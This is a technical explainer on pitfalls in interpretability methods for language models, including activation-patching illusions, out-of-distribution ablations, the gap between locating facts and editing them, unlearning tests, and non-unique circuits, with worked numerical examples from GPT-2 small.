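In GPT-2 small, a gradient search found a direction in the feedforward sublayer of layer 8, which is not part of the known IOI circuit. Swapping the activation along that direction lowered the logit difference by about 1.3, while swapping the sublayer's entire hidden activation raised it by about 0.4.

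Swapping whole neurons avoids the problem in the tiny model because $n_2$ is 0 in both runs, but it doesn't when neurons cancel each other. Suppose both neurons equal $x$, and the output adds $2n_1 - 2n_2$, which is always zero. Swapping both neurons leaves the output unchanged, but swapping only the first gives $1 - 2 - 2 = -3$. The dormant direction is now the difference between the neurons. Ranking neurons by their predicted effect makes this problem more likely, since it would select $n_1$ and leave out $n_2$, which cancels it. The Gemma-2-2B experiment on state capitals ranked neurons this way, so its small sets may have the same problem. Swapping more directions at once doesn't prevent it either, because the illusion also occurs in larger subspaces.

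Swapping the whole sublayer as well can reveal the problem. If swapping a few neurons changes the answer but swapping the whole sublayer doesn't, either those neurons have activated a dormant path or other neurons in the donor run counteract their effect. Measuring the sublayer's output along the affected direction on ordinary prompts helps distinguish these cases, because a dormant path would show almost no variation there. Repeating the search with random weights is another useful check. In GPT-2 small, such a search found a direction with an even larger effect, so the effect reflects the search more than the sublayer.

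Ahmad and colleagues cite a published reply that disputes this claim. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an illusion, since the swap does change the answer through a real causal path. A path that is dormant on IOI prompts might also be active on other text. The result would then be misleading about how the model completes names, but correct about the effect the direction can have.

### Activations the model never produces

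An overwritten activation may also lie far from anything the model would compute on that prompt. Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may result from pushing the model into such states. They suggest either freezing the normalisation during ablation or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream most.

The scale that Ahmad and colleagues use for their neurons gives a way to check how far a substitute $v$ goes:

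$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's values on a statement and on its opposite, and $\Delta$ is the second value minus the first. Suppose a neuron's value is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives $\lambda = -4$, which moves the neuron four times as far past the midpoint as a full swap would. On the false statement it gives $\lambda = +4$, which strengthens the signal for "false" instead of removing it. The average damage over both statements might look modest, even though the intervention was extreme on each.

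Mean ablation can overshoot in the same way when two statements produce similar values. If a neuron's values are 4.6 and 4.4 and its dataset mean is 4, $\lambda$ is −5 on the first statement. A large $\lambda$ means that the substitute doesn't fit this pair of statements, but 4 may still be an ordinary value for that neuron on other prompts.

Checking one neuron at a time can also miss an impossible combination. In the example with cancelling neurons, 1 and −1 are both normal values, but the two neurons are never different. A better measure compares the whole activation with the covariance of real ones:

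$$d^2 = (\tilde{o} - \mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\tilde{o} - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the sublayer's normal activations. If $d^2$ is far above its range on held-out prompts, the substitute is unusual. A low value is weaker evidence, because the substitute can still conflict with the rest of the stream, as in resample ablation.

An extreme state can also make a component look essential when it only supplies a constant, as with the components that set the scale. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes a way to recognise such components without overwriting anything, by removing the task from the input and checking whether the component's contribution changes. The contribution changes if the component matters for the task, but not if it acts like a bias.

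### Locating a fact and editing it

Editing a sublayer's weights seems an obvious practical test of whether a fact resides there, because the edit should change the fact. Causal tracing, a kind of denoising that corrupts the subject of a sentence with noise and then restores clean activations, had suggested that models recall facts in the feedforward sublayers of the middle layers. Researchers then successfully changed facts by editing weights in those sublayers.

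*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing was a poor guide to which layers are best to edit, and that edits to other layers could work better. A successful edit at a layer that tracing identified doesn't show that editing works better where the tracing effect is stronger, or that other layers would work less well. Testing these claims requires making the same edit at every layer and comparing its success with the tracing effect there.

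Editing a layer can change a model's answer even if that layer doesn't store the original fact. Suppose layer 5 adds 3 logits for Paris and layer 9 adds nothing. An editor can train layer 9 to add 6 logits for Rome whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up. The model now answers Rome, although the original fact is still in layer 5. The edit shows that a change at layer 9 can override the answer, whereas tracing tests whether restoring a layer's activation brings the answer back.

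Finding where a fact affects the output doesn't necessarily show which weights hold it. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares a specialised model with the base model it came from. Moving activations from one to the other shows where information starts to influence the output, but the sublayer found this way may only be collecting information from earlier sublayers. Moving the weights instead gives more direct evidence about where the information comes from.

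The difference matters for unlearning, which aims to make a model lose knowledge. An override at layer 9 would pass a test that only checks the model's answer, even though the knowledge remains. Erasing layer 5 could fail the same test if a later sublayer can supply the same fact. Ahmad and colleagues list evaluations of unlearning among the uses of ablation that self-repair undermines. A stricter test would be to ablate the edited sublayer and see whether the old answer returns.

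### Several circuits for one behaviour

If either A or B is enough, then a circuit containing only A restores the full 4 logits, and so does one containing only B. Both pass a test of sufficiency, but neither is the only circuit that does. A behaviour with ten steps, each of which either of two components could perform, has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ smallest circuits that all work equally well. Oskin's search from random starting points sometimes found sets with no members in common, which is consistent with this.

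A search that returns the same circuit on every run may break ties the same way each time. A second search that excludes the first circuit's components can look for alternatives. If the new circuit also passes, the first was sufficient but not unique. If it fails, alternatives may still exist, because two circuits may share a step that has no substitute, and excluding that step makes every alternative fail. Excluding one component at a time avoids this problem.

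Testing a circuit only in an otherwise normal model also fails to reveal that backup components are missing from the circuit. When Gong and colleagues added the heads they had recovered to an incomplete indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, their measure of what the circuit missed fell from 0.47 to 0.24. A useful test removes the same few components from both the circuit and the full model. If the full model's performance drops much less, the circuit lacks components that could take over from the removed ones.

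Heads outside a circuit can also counteract it. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues lowered the logit difference by 3.68 when they replaced the outputs of all 144 attention heads with those from a contrasting prompt. Replacing only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered it more, by about 4.7. Some of the other 118 heads must therefore lower the logit difference once the circuit is disabled. A circuit can score above 1 in MIB by omitting such heads.
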